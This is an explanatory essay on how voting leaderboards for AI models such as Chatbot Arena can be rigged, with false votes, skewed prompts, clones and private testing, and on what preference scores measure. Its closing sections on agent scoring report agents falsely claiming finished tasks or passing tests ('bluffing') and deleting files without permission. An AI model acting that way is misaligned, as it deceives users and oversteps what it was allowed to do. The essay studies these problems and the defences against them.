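In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) added false votes to 1.7 million real ones from Chatbot Arena. Their simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be present. The table lists votes separately from *interactions*, which also include the comparisons that the attacker abandons without voting.

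| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| GPT-4o mini, 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Casting the roughly one thousand votes in the paper's headline figure takes some 65,000 visits to the site, which are much harder to conceal. Models near the bottom of the ranking were easier to move because they had fewer real votes.

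In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had their attacker vote on every pair to waste fewer comparisons. They used the same source of votes and promoted models that started at about 92nd place on average. With 20,000 new comparisons, voting only when the target appeared raised it about four places, and voting on every pair raised it about ten. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared, which confirms that, under the scoring rule, a vote also affects models outside the pair.

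Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. This figure isn't directly comparable with the thousand votes in the other study, because Min and colleagues count every comparison, including those without the target model. In their results, the target rose an average of ten places with 20,000 comparisons, or 2,000 comparisons per place.

The gains were smaller in a more realistic test with 25 models, in which a classifier had to guess which models had written the answers. An attacker with access to past votes gained about five places on average, and one who knew only the public scores gained about three. When 100,000 honest votes arrived at the same time, they reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place on average.

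### Defences against false votes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. They describe the cost of an attack as

cost = accounts needed × cost per account + actions × cost per action + preparation.

Each defence raises one of these terms. Limits on how often one account can act increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. Requiring an email or phone login makes each account more expensive, and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors, does the same for each action. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences, nearly all of it for preparation. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users when the researchers began, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA when they published.

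Sites can also look for suspicious voting records. One test in the paper calculates how likely an honest person would be to cast a user's votes, given the current ratings, and flags users with very unlikely records. It catches crude attackers but misses careful ones. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose more of the careful ones but would make the leaderboard less accurate.

Another option is to discard individual votes that contradict the ratings. Min and colleagues removed every vote in which a model with more than a 70% expected chance of winning had lost, and their attacker still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also removes honest votes. If a model is expected to win 75% of the time, a quarter of the honest votes go against it, and discarding them would make it appear to win every time.

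### Skewed prompts and extra opponents

A voter can also help a model while judging every answer honestly, by choosing prompts that favor it. Suppose model A wins 45% of its votes against B in most languages but 80% in one language. If one vote in seven comes from that language, A wins half its votes against B overall. Checks for dishonest votes will find none, because only the mix of prompts has changed.

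*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls this *strategic prompting* and compares it with *strategic voting*, which means casting false votes, and *strategic nomination*, which means entering copies of another model that tends to lose to the favoured model but beat its rivals. The example of C′ in the section on voting rules showed why such copies change a Borda-type ranking. The researchers tested all three strategies on a public set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models.

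| Strategy | What the test added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| False votes | up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Skewed prompts | up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Extra opponents | up to 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Extra opponents, then skewed prompts | both of the above | 45 places |

The 20-place gain came from a slow method that calculated the effect of each possible vote before casting it. With this method, 23 models rose more than ten places, and every model below second place could rise at least one place. A method that followed a fixed rule needed much less computation. It raised models by at most 15 places but moved 15 models into the top five, compared with 8 for the slow method. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

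The effect of extra opponents varied much more. One model rose from 19th to 4th place, but most gained between one and seven places, and the average best gain was 2.7. The 45-place gain from the combined strategy is also an extreme case, since only nine models rose more than ten places that way.

Models that start just below a cluster of close rivals tend to rise the most places, because a small increase in score moves them past many others. A jump of 15 places can therefore come from a modest change in score.

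Ordinary entries can have similar effects without anyone intending it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the real data, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Removing Claude models had the strongest effect, partly because they appeared in so many comparisons. Removing the same number of votes at random produced some of this movement, but not all of it.

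### How far the offline results carry over

The prompting results probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. For each model, the researchers picked the language in which it ranked highest and added copies of existing votes in that language, sometimes with as few as 20 votes to copy. A model can do well in 20 votes by luck, and copying them hundreds of times makes that luck look like skill, whereas new votes would show the model's real win rate. The researchers also found that models tended to gain more when there were fewer votes in their best language. Their largest examples were in Hungarian, Croatian and Scots. Still, a second test with broad categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, produced gains of up to 14 places, so small samples may not explain the whole effect.

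The test of extra opponents also uses copied votes, so each added copy of a model has exactly the original's record, including wins and losses that were due to luck. A real copy would collect new votes. Ordinary users would cast them, so the attacker would not have to, but the site would have to accept ten copies of the same model.

A leaderboard's size offers some protection against manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its size to double and found that the number of votes needed for a given rise grows roughly in proportion to the total. An attack that adds 10% to the votes takes 10,000 votes on their dataset, but it would take about 920,000 on Arena's text leaderboard as of November. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for search and code, are closer in size to their dataset. The researchers did not try any of the strategies on a live site,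 where bot protection and logins would also make manipulation harder.

They propose several defences. A site could sort prompts into groups and give each group a fixed weight, so that a flood of prompts in one language would not change that language's influence. It could also refuse many similar models at once. For extra opponents in particular, they suggest *harmonic weighting*, based on a version of the Borda count that Nauru uses in its elections. They first rank the models by head-to-head results, then give each win by the model at rank *r* the weight

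(1 − β) + β/*r*

and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted wins. When β is 0, every win counts equally. With β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts about three times as much as a win by the tenth, so copies of weak models have less influence.

| β | Largest gain from extra opponents | Average best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places |
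| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places |

The weighting limits the extreme cases but doesn't improve the average, and at full strength it makes the average worse. It also changes the ranking even when nobody is cheating. At β = 0.75, the reported rank correlation with the ordinary leaderboard implies that about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap places. The scores would no longer convert into win rates by the usual formula, because wins by different models count for different amounts.

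### Private testing and the best of many scores

A developer doesn't need to touch the votes to benefit from chance. It can test many versions of a model in private and release only the one with the highest score. If *N* versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of σ, the highest score will on average be too high by

c(*N*) × σ,

where c(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal variables: 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 1,000 votes per version, σ is about 11 Elo points, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high.

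Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten since January. The researchers drew on about two million comparisons and accused the site of favouring a few large companies. Arena replied point by point. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

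| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private testing | Only a few companies seemed to know about it, and no academic lab used it | The policy was public from March 2024 and open to every developer |
| Effect on scores | About 100 points from testing ten versions, in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive |
| Identical entries | Two copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between | The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise |
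| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models |
| Training on arena data | Raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% | Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not apply to human votes |

The largest disagreement is over how many points a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues report a gain of 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in their detailed account of the simulation. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The formula above supports this, since a 100-point gain from ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena's figure is plausible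 for identical versions, because the formula gives a gain of about 14 points for the best of 50 with 3,000 votes each, and ties would reduce that somewhat.

The versions of a model that a company tests on Arena usually differ in strength, so the highest score reflects both quality and luck. If ten versions differ in true strength with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each has 1,000 votes, the winner will score about 35 points above the average version. About 27 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and 8 are luck. Arena considers the real part a benefit, because testing has helped the developer find its best model. New votes gradually remove the luck, but the 27 points remain, and a competitor that doesn't know it can test ten versions doesn't get them.

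Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without disclosing that they were the same. Their scores differed by 17 points, which is only about 1.1 standard errors, so Arena is right that the gap is unremarkable. Yet a developer who could publish only the higher score would have gained four places from noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

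The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues separate fully open-source models from those whose developers release only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In their count, weight-only models received 29.7% of the data, which brings the total for both groups to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

Arena also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena shows leading models more often, so the companies that make them collect more user prompts and can train on them. The Arena-Hard result suggests that such training helps with arena-style prompts, but nobody in the dispute measured how much it raises a score based on human votes.

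### Llama 4 Maverick and the current rules

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation and listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", reached second place on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version Meta released to the public behaved differently, but many users assumed that they could download the model with that score, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

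LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included "Experimental". When LMArena tested the public version, it scored below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

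The score could mislead people even without false votes, because it belonged to a model the public could not use. Voters may well have preferred the experimental version's answers, and the score may have measured that preference accurately.

Arena has since tightened its policy, most recently on April 30, 2026. A developer can put a model on Arena early, but it must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and it must release that model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the public version. Developers must also keep a model available for at least 30 days. Arena will not stop testing a public model once it has started, so a developer can't withdraw a released model because the early votes look bad.

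Arena still allows private testing, under looser rules. Every developer may test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels, as far as Arena's capacity allows, and may withdraw them at any time. Arena shares the results only with the developer. If the developer then releases one version, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned this label only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel, and only until the model had 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are needed or whether the private votes still count towards the final score. If they do, any luck that helped the released version score best in private testing will still raise its final score, though by less as new votes come in.

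Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. The April 2026 policy includes neither, but it adopts something close to another of their proposals, a public list of retired models. They had counted 205 models that Arena had stopped showing, compared with 47 on its official list.

### Clones as lottery tickets

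Entering many versions of a model would still give a company an advantage if every result were published, because readers mostly notice the company's best rank. Hays and colleagues show this for a leaderboard where every vote is honest, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and there is no private testing.

Suppose ten equally good models from ten companies compete, each with the same number of votes. Chance decides which one comes first, so each has a 10% probability of winning. If one company enters a second copy of its model, its probability of winning rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. With five copies in all, it rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues call this the *lottery-ticket effect*. Each copy receives its own random sample of votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy is luckiest.

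The lottery-ticket effect occurs only because a limited number of votes leaves the scores inexact. The effect of clones on a ranking with cycles is different, because B would still have overtaken A after C′ entered even with unlimited votes.

The other models also have to compete against a clone, which could help or harm its owner. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. Under those conditions, another copy always helps a company whose model has a reasonable chance, but no certainty, of winning a leaderboard the company cares about. That leaderboard may be a narrower one, such as a ranking of open-weight models or of models below a certain price.

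Adding a single clone raised some models seven or more places in simulations of new votes that treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026, as the truth. The gains were largest on the boards for coding, expert prompts and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text board. Models gained the most in parts of the ranking where many models had similar scores, and those at the very top or bottom gained almost nothing.

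A rough calculation gives similar results. If a model is entered as two copies with 1,000 votes each, the higher of the two scores is about 6 points too high on average. On Arena's text leaderboard in November, 34 points separated the top 15 models, or about 2.4 points per place, so 6 points would raise a model two or three places.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues' remedy, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, requires each company to commit to a ranking of its own models. The site fits the Bradley-Terry scores as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its company ranked above it.

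Suppose that a company enters two identical copies, X and X′, and ranks X first.

| Outcome of the votes | Fitted scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| X is luckier | X 1,512, X′ 1,500 | X 1,512, X′ 1,500 |
| X′ is luckier | X 1,500, X′ 1,512 | X 1,500, X′ 1,500 |

The company's best corrected score is always the fitted score of X. Because X′ can never finish above X, entering it doesn't give the company a second chance at a higher score. The site doesn't need to detect clones, which would be difficult because companies could disguise them with small changes.

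In the researchers' simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, although some models still gained up to two places because the clone changed the competition. The rankings also became more accurate, because the companies' knowledge of their own models helped correct some of the random errors. This improvement disappeared only when the companies' own rankings had very many mistakes.

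Companies may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly, though. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one has a chance of winning a leaderboard, the one for open-weight models. If the company ranks the closed model first, bad luck for that model will also pull down the open one. The company may therefore rank the open model first. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard can prevent this, but then two models could appear in different orders on different boards. Another variant ignores the company's ranking whenever there are enough votes to separate its models.

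A harder problem is that models arrive over time. A company could enter a clone, wait for its score, and then enter another clone ranked above it if the score was disappointing. The guarantee covers only models entered together, so a live arena would need rules about later additions. Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't ask companies to rank their own models.

Private testing can make the method more useful because it lets a company learn how its models compare. Hays and colleagues argue that such testing gives no unfair advantage from luck if the site calculates the public ranking only from votes collected afterwards.

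### What has happened outside simulations

The known cases of companies exploiting a leaderboard involve choosing which models to enter. Singh and colleagues observed 27 private versions from Meta on the live site, and LMArena confirmed the facts about Maverick. Singh and colleagues also entered duplicate Aya models, showing that, at least in March 2025, a developer could enter the same model twice under different labels. None of this proves that companies chose versions because of scores that were high by chance, since the private results are not public.

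There is much less evidence on false votes. The two voting studies from January 2025 and *Leaderboard Hacking* all used simulations to avoid contaminating the real votes. Chatbot Arena said in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' January 2025 paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. But careful manipulation is hard to detect, and Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can't check this claim.

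People outside the AI companies also have a motive to manipulate rankings. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* describes a prediction-market contract that pays out according to the order of models on Arena's leaderboard. It also lists a contract, with $77,500 in trades, on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with at least 1,530 points. A single point can decide such a bet, so a trader could profit from a change too small to interest a model's developer. This is a reason to watch for false votes around such thresholds, but it doesn't show that anyone has cast them.

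## What a preference score measures

A model's score on Arena's text leaderboard predicts how often the site's users will prefer its answers to those of other models. Many readers take the score for a measure of how capable the model is, or how often it is right, and they can make this mistake even when the votes are honest, the fit is correct and the intervals are narrow. How far preference differs from capability or correctness depends on what the judges can see, what they ask about and when they vote.

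### When an answer key is the judge

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model does little by itself to make a preference score differ from accuracy. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, gave 29 language models 5,180 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, such as which fault best explains an alert from an air handling unit. They then compared the models in pairs on each question, and one model beat another if it answered correctly and the other did not. Questions that both got right or both got wrong did not count. The Elo scores fitted to the resulting 633,252 wins and losses correlated with accuracy at 0.993.

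The agreement is almost guaranteed because, as in the mathematics benchmarks described earlier, the more accurate of two models always wins more of the questions that only one of them solved. The two measures can still scale its lead differently.

When every model answers every exam question, the fit adds little except a scale. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that it was right on about 54% of the questions that only one of the two answered correctly. The method would add more if the models had answered different sets of questions, because it could then compare them indirectly through other models.

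De Silva and colleagues also used the fit to calculate intervals, which put Claude Opus 4.6 clearly ahead of the next two models. But as they explain elsewhere in the paper, this calculation treats related questions as independent. The questions come from only 118 maintenance rules, and a model's answers to questions about the same rule are strongly correlated, so the 5,180 questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. A test that compares the models rule by rule finds no significant difference between the top two (p = 0.51).

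So if the judge is accurate, pairwise scores recover the models' accuracy. When an arena ranks models differently from an exam, the judges or the questions are the most likely reason.

### Taking style out of the score

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. In *RSI Arena*, where visitors compared models that AI agents had trained, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. *Style control* tries to remove this tendency by adding features of the two answers to the regression. Arena uses four: length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. For each feature f, the added variable is

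z = (f(i) − f(j)) / (f(i) + f(j)),

rescaled so that its standard deviation over all votes is 1. An answer of 600 tokens against one of 400 gives 0.2 before rescaling. The log-odds of a win become

θ(i) − θ(j) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄.

Arena has shown these adjusted strengths by default since May 2025.

A feature's coefficient β is the change in an answer's log-odds of winning when it exceeds the other answer by one standard deviation on that feature. The table lists the coefficients that Arena published in 2024 and those from RSI Arena's two voting rounds, all converted to Elo points.

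| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 29 | 68 |
| List items | 5 | 51 | 39 |
| Headers | 4 | −1 | 20 |
| Bold passages | 3 | 39 | −1 |

The RSI Arena columns come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, so chance accounts for much of the variation, but it is unlikely to explain why the list coefficients in both rounds are so far above Arena's. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the regression has to divide a shared effect among these features, and the division can change with a different set of votes.

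A style-controlled score describes how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, which users rarely see. Suppose A's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than B's. With Arena's coefficient, style control reduces A's lead by 43 points. If the two models then have equal scores, A will still win 56% of the votes on their actual answers.

Whether A should lose those points depends on why longer answers win. Suppose voters ignore length and only want every part of their question answered. On prompts where A covers more than usual, its answer is both longer and more likely to win. The regression includes length but not completeness, so length gets a positive coefficient, and the adjustment deducts points from every model that is routinely thorough. The coefficient and the deduction could be the same if voters were instead impressed by padding.

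These cases are hard to tell apart, as one model in RSI Arena shows. In the first round, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers with a median of 61 tokens, a few short sentences. With style control on, it finished 207 points behind NVIDIA Instruct, the reference model. After more training, its median answer was 508 tokens and the gap was 35 points. Style control should have removed any gain from length alone. The new answers may have been much more useful, or a single coefficient may correct poorly for very short answers.

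### The Compar:IA study

*What Wins a Vote?* examines style control using 137,293 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, where one of the paper's three authors works. The researchers measured only the text on screen when the user voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. They compared a raw ranking, one that controls for formatting, and one that also controls for length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. Their main measure of vocabulary is the share of different words within a moving 50-word window, which hardly depends on an answer's total length.

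The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
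| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Most of the effects shrink as the researchers add more features, because the estimate for a feature tested alone includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Bold text and varied vocabulary remain most clearly linked to winning, with effects of 18 and 27 Elo points respectively.

These modest effects change the ranking considerably. With all the features in the fit, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-OSS 120B, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The correlation between the raw and adjusted scores was 0.93, so many of these moves were past models with similar scores. Adding the other features to formatting barely improved the fit's classification of individual votes, from 63.5% correct to 64.2%.

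If style control removes a bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that have correct answers. The researchers checked this by computing rank correlations with seven benchmarks, using only models that appeared in both rankings.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting removed | All features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
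| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Removing formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and removing everything lowered it on six. None of the changes is statistically significant, and the seven results are not independent because they involve many of the same models. The study therefore gives no sign that adjusted rankings track capability better, but it doesn't show that they track it worse. The benchmarks also mostly cover science, mathematics and programming, so style control could make a ranking fairer for letters or travel advice without changing its correlation with the benchmarks.

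The comparison with the Epoch index, the broadest of the benchmarks, also doesn't include the two models with the most striking changes in rank. On the day the researchers looked at Compar:IA's live site, style control, which is on by default there, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Other results fit the idea that length partly reflects quality. Among shorter answers, a difference of one standard deviation in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if short answers often leave something out. The effect of bold text fell from 15.8% in conversations with one user message to 3.1% in those with more than one, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Formatting may matter less once a user has seen more of what each model can do. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups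 of conversations may differ in other ways.

To separate bias from quality, an arena would have to randomly vary whether users see the same content with or without formatting. Until an arena does this, the researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large difference between a model's two ranks shows that its place depends on presentation, but not which rank it deserves.

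### Appearance and accuracy

The harshest critics think no correction can make the votes reliable. Surge AI, which sells human data labelling to AI developers and so offers an alternative to volunteer votes, argues that users skim for two seconds and pick the answer that looks more impressive. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

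The examples show that voters sometimes choose answers with obvious errors, but the 52% is hard to accept as a general rate. If the 500 votes were a random sample of decisive votes, users would have agreed with Surge AI's reviewers less often than chance. The experts in Chiang and colleagues' study agreed with users on 73% to 83% of comparisons, although those comparisons were probably easier to judge because they were between GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models. The 52% also depends on how the reviewers chose the votes and counted ties.

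*RSI Arena* accepts a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers, and it filters out other doubtful votes. It rejected 23% of the votes in its first round and 9% in its second. Across its ten models, human ratings in the first round correlated at 0.73 with progress on benchmarks, so users' preferences were far from arbitrary. The ratings tracked some abilities much better than others. They correlated at 0.95 with WildBench, a test of everyday requests graded by an AI judge, but the model with the best score on a mathematics competition finished eighth in the human ratings.

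Arena's own data support a milder version of the criticism. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software extracts the claims in an answer that someone could check on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, by more if the difference is larger. The final scores minimise

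(1 − w) × (error in predicting votes) + w × (error in predicting factual comparisons),

plus a small penalty on large scores. The default weight w is 25%.

In about 130,000 text comparisons, 87% of the claims were true, which at an average of five claims per answer leaves about two false claims for every three answers. A model's preference score correlated positively but weakly with its factual score, and most of the models that users liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. Users' votes are therefore weak evidence of which model makes fewer false claims, though users do not seem to prefer falsehoods.

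Arena argues that rewarding style is legitimate because clear presentation is part of a good answer, and that it is better to measure errors directly than to penalise formatting in the hope of catching them. But because the direct measure averages over claims, an answer with one true claim scores higher than an answer with nineteen true claims and one false one. Arena relies on the votes to stop models from gaining an advantage by saying little. The 25% weight is a judgement about how much accuracy matters, and a hospital and a novelist would probably choose different values.

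### Which prompts and which users

Even if every vote were correct, the score would be an average over the prompts people happened to submit. A different mix of them can change which of two models leads even if neither model changes, as with the skewed prompts in the previous section.

Such shifts occur even when no one chooses prompts to help a model, and there is no neutral mix of prompts to return to. When Arena began counting votes from interrupted direct chats in May 2026, it warned that these chats contain longer and harder requests and more coding. It corrected the votes for bias but did not treat the harder prompts as something to correct.

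A preference score also depends on the users. The raw rankings of Compar:IA and Arena correlated at 0.79 across the 49 models that appear on both sites. The correlation was no higher with Arena's ranking for French prompts (0.78, over 40 models), so language alone doesn't explain the difference. The two sites also attract different people, who may bring different tasks.

Arenas publish separate rankings for categories such as coding and creative writing, but two coding prompts can still favour different models. The method called Prompt-to-Leaderboard goes further, by training a language model to read a prompt x and produce a strength for every competitor on that prompt:

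*p*(i beats j on x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(i, x) − θ(j, x)))).

A company could run its customers' requests through this model and average the predictions to get a ranking for its own work. But prompts rarely recur, so each prediction relies on votes about similar prompts. An analyst can use held-out votes to test the predictions on average, but can't collect enough votes on each prompt to check its ranking. For an unusual task, a prompt-specific ranking may be mostly guesswork.

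### Changing competitors and rising standards

The same score can mean different things at different times, because scores are relative to the competitors. Suppose a leaderboard has nine models and keeps their average score at 1,000. A tenth model joins with a score of 1,200, which would raise the average to 1,020, so the leaderboard subtracts 20 points from every model. The nine older models now have lower scores, although their answers and the votes between them have not changed.

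This happened to NVIDIA Instruct, the only model in both rounds of *RSI Arena*. Its style-controlled score fell by more than 30 points, mainly because most of its opponents had improved. *RSI Arena* therefore reports each model's gap to NVIDIA Instruct instead of its score. By that measure, eight of the ten models improved, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Fixing one model's score removes the arbitrary shift, but it works only while the site keeps serving that model unchanged and collecting votes on it. It also doesn't help when the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, because a new competitor can then change the gaps too.

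The judges can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. All the votes compare fixed model versions, so any change in the verdicts must come from the voters, their prompts or the site. On the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, and overall from 15.5% to 23.3%.

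The ranking was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend at all.

The researchers tried to rule out other causes. The rise was steeper, at 2.30 points a month, when they compared votes by the same voter on the same pair. People who arrived in 2024 were also harsher from their first vote than those who arrived in 2023. The effect remained after controlling for language, difficulty and changes to the site. The vote records contain labels for the prompts but not their text, so a shift towards harder requests within a label could still explain part of the effect. The records also identify voters by network address, which several people may share.

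During the same period, the models on the site improved greatly. The researchers estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end, so their share did not track the improvement.

Rising standards can still affect Bradley-Terry scores a little if the analyst counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 60% of decisive votes while the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%. If there are no other ties, the stronger model's measured lead shrinks from 59 Elo points to 54.

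The study proposes a correction for absolute verdicts. It estimates how harsh voters were each month from their verdicts on other unchanged models, then subtracts that estimate from the score of the model being measured. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Scoring agents by what they do

Voting on answers works when users can read and compare them, but few users would inspect the records of two long AI agent sessions side by side. An agent may run commands, edit files and search the web for an hour before it reports back. In one week of agent sessions that Arena analysed, the average session involved about 16 tool calls, and a typical coding session produced about 1,000 lines of code.

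Agent Arena, the leaderboard that Arena launched on June 4, 2026, therefore does not use pairwise votes. It randomly assigns a model to each session and records what happens. At launch, it used five signals.

| Signal | What it records |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final approval or disapproval of a task |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages |
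| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Command recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after causing an error |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist |

For each signal, a model's score is its *treatment effect*, as in a medical trial:

effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome with a randomly chosen model.

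If users approve 70% of tasks with one model and 62% with a randomly chosen model, the first model's effect is +8 percentage points. Models are assigned randomly because users who chose their own might give their hardest tasks to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse. Random assignment also partly protects against rising standards, since the same users judge all the models in the same period. Recent sessions count for more so that the scores reflect current conditions.

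Arena averages the five effects to get the overall ranking. Two of the five signals are about handling tools, so an agent's technical errors get 40% of the weight and its users' reactions get 60%. Users did not choose these weights, and those who care only about the finished work might prefer different ones.

The scores also depend on how each signal is defined. The first version of steerability measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a correction, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score. On September 30, Arena changed the signal to cover every turn that it can judge. Command recovery had a similar flaw, because an agent that never caused an error got no credit for avoiding one. In October, Arena began counting failures per command instead, using a language model to identify which failures were the agent's fault. Many models' scores shifted. According to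 Arena, the current index combines four signals: task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and command reliability. By November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models.

Three of the five original signals still depend on what the user notices, so an agent does better on them when its false claims of success are more convincing. For example, an agent that falsely reports that all its tests passed may get an approval and a compliment. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a request undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

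On October 8, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for such behaviour. It ranks models on three kinds of failure, which 杨 (2026) defines in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*. An *unauthorised action* is one that nobody asked for, *false attribution* means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source, and *deceptive completion* means claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reported that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have made checks.

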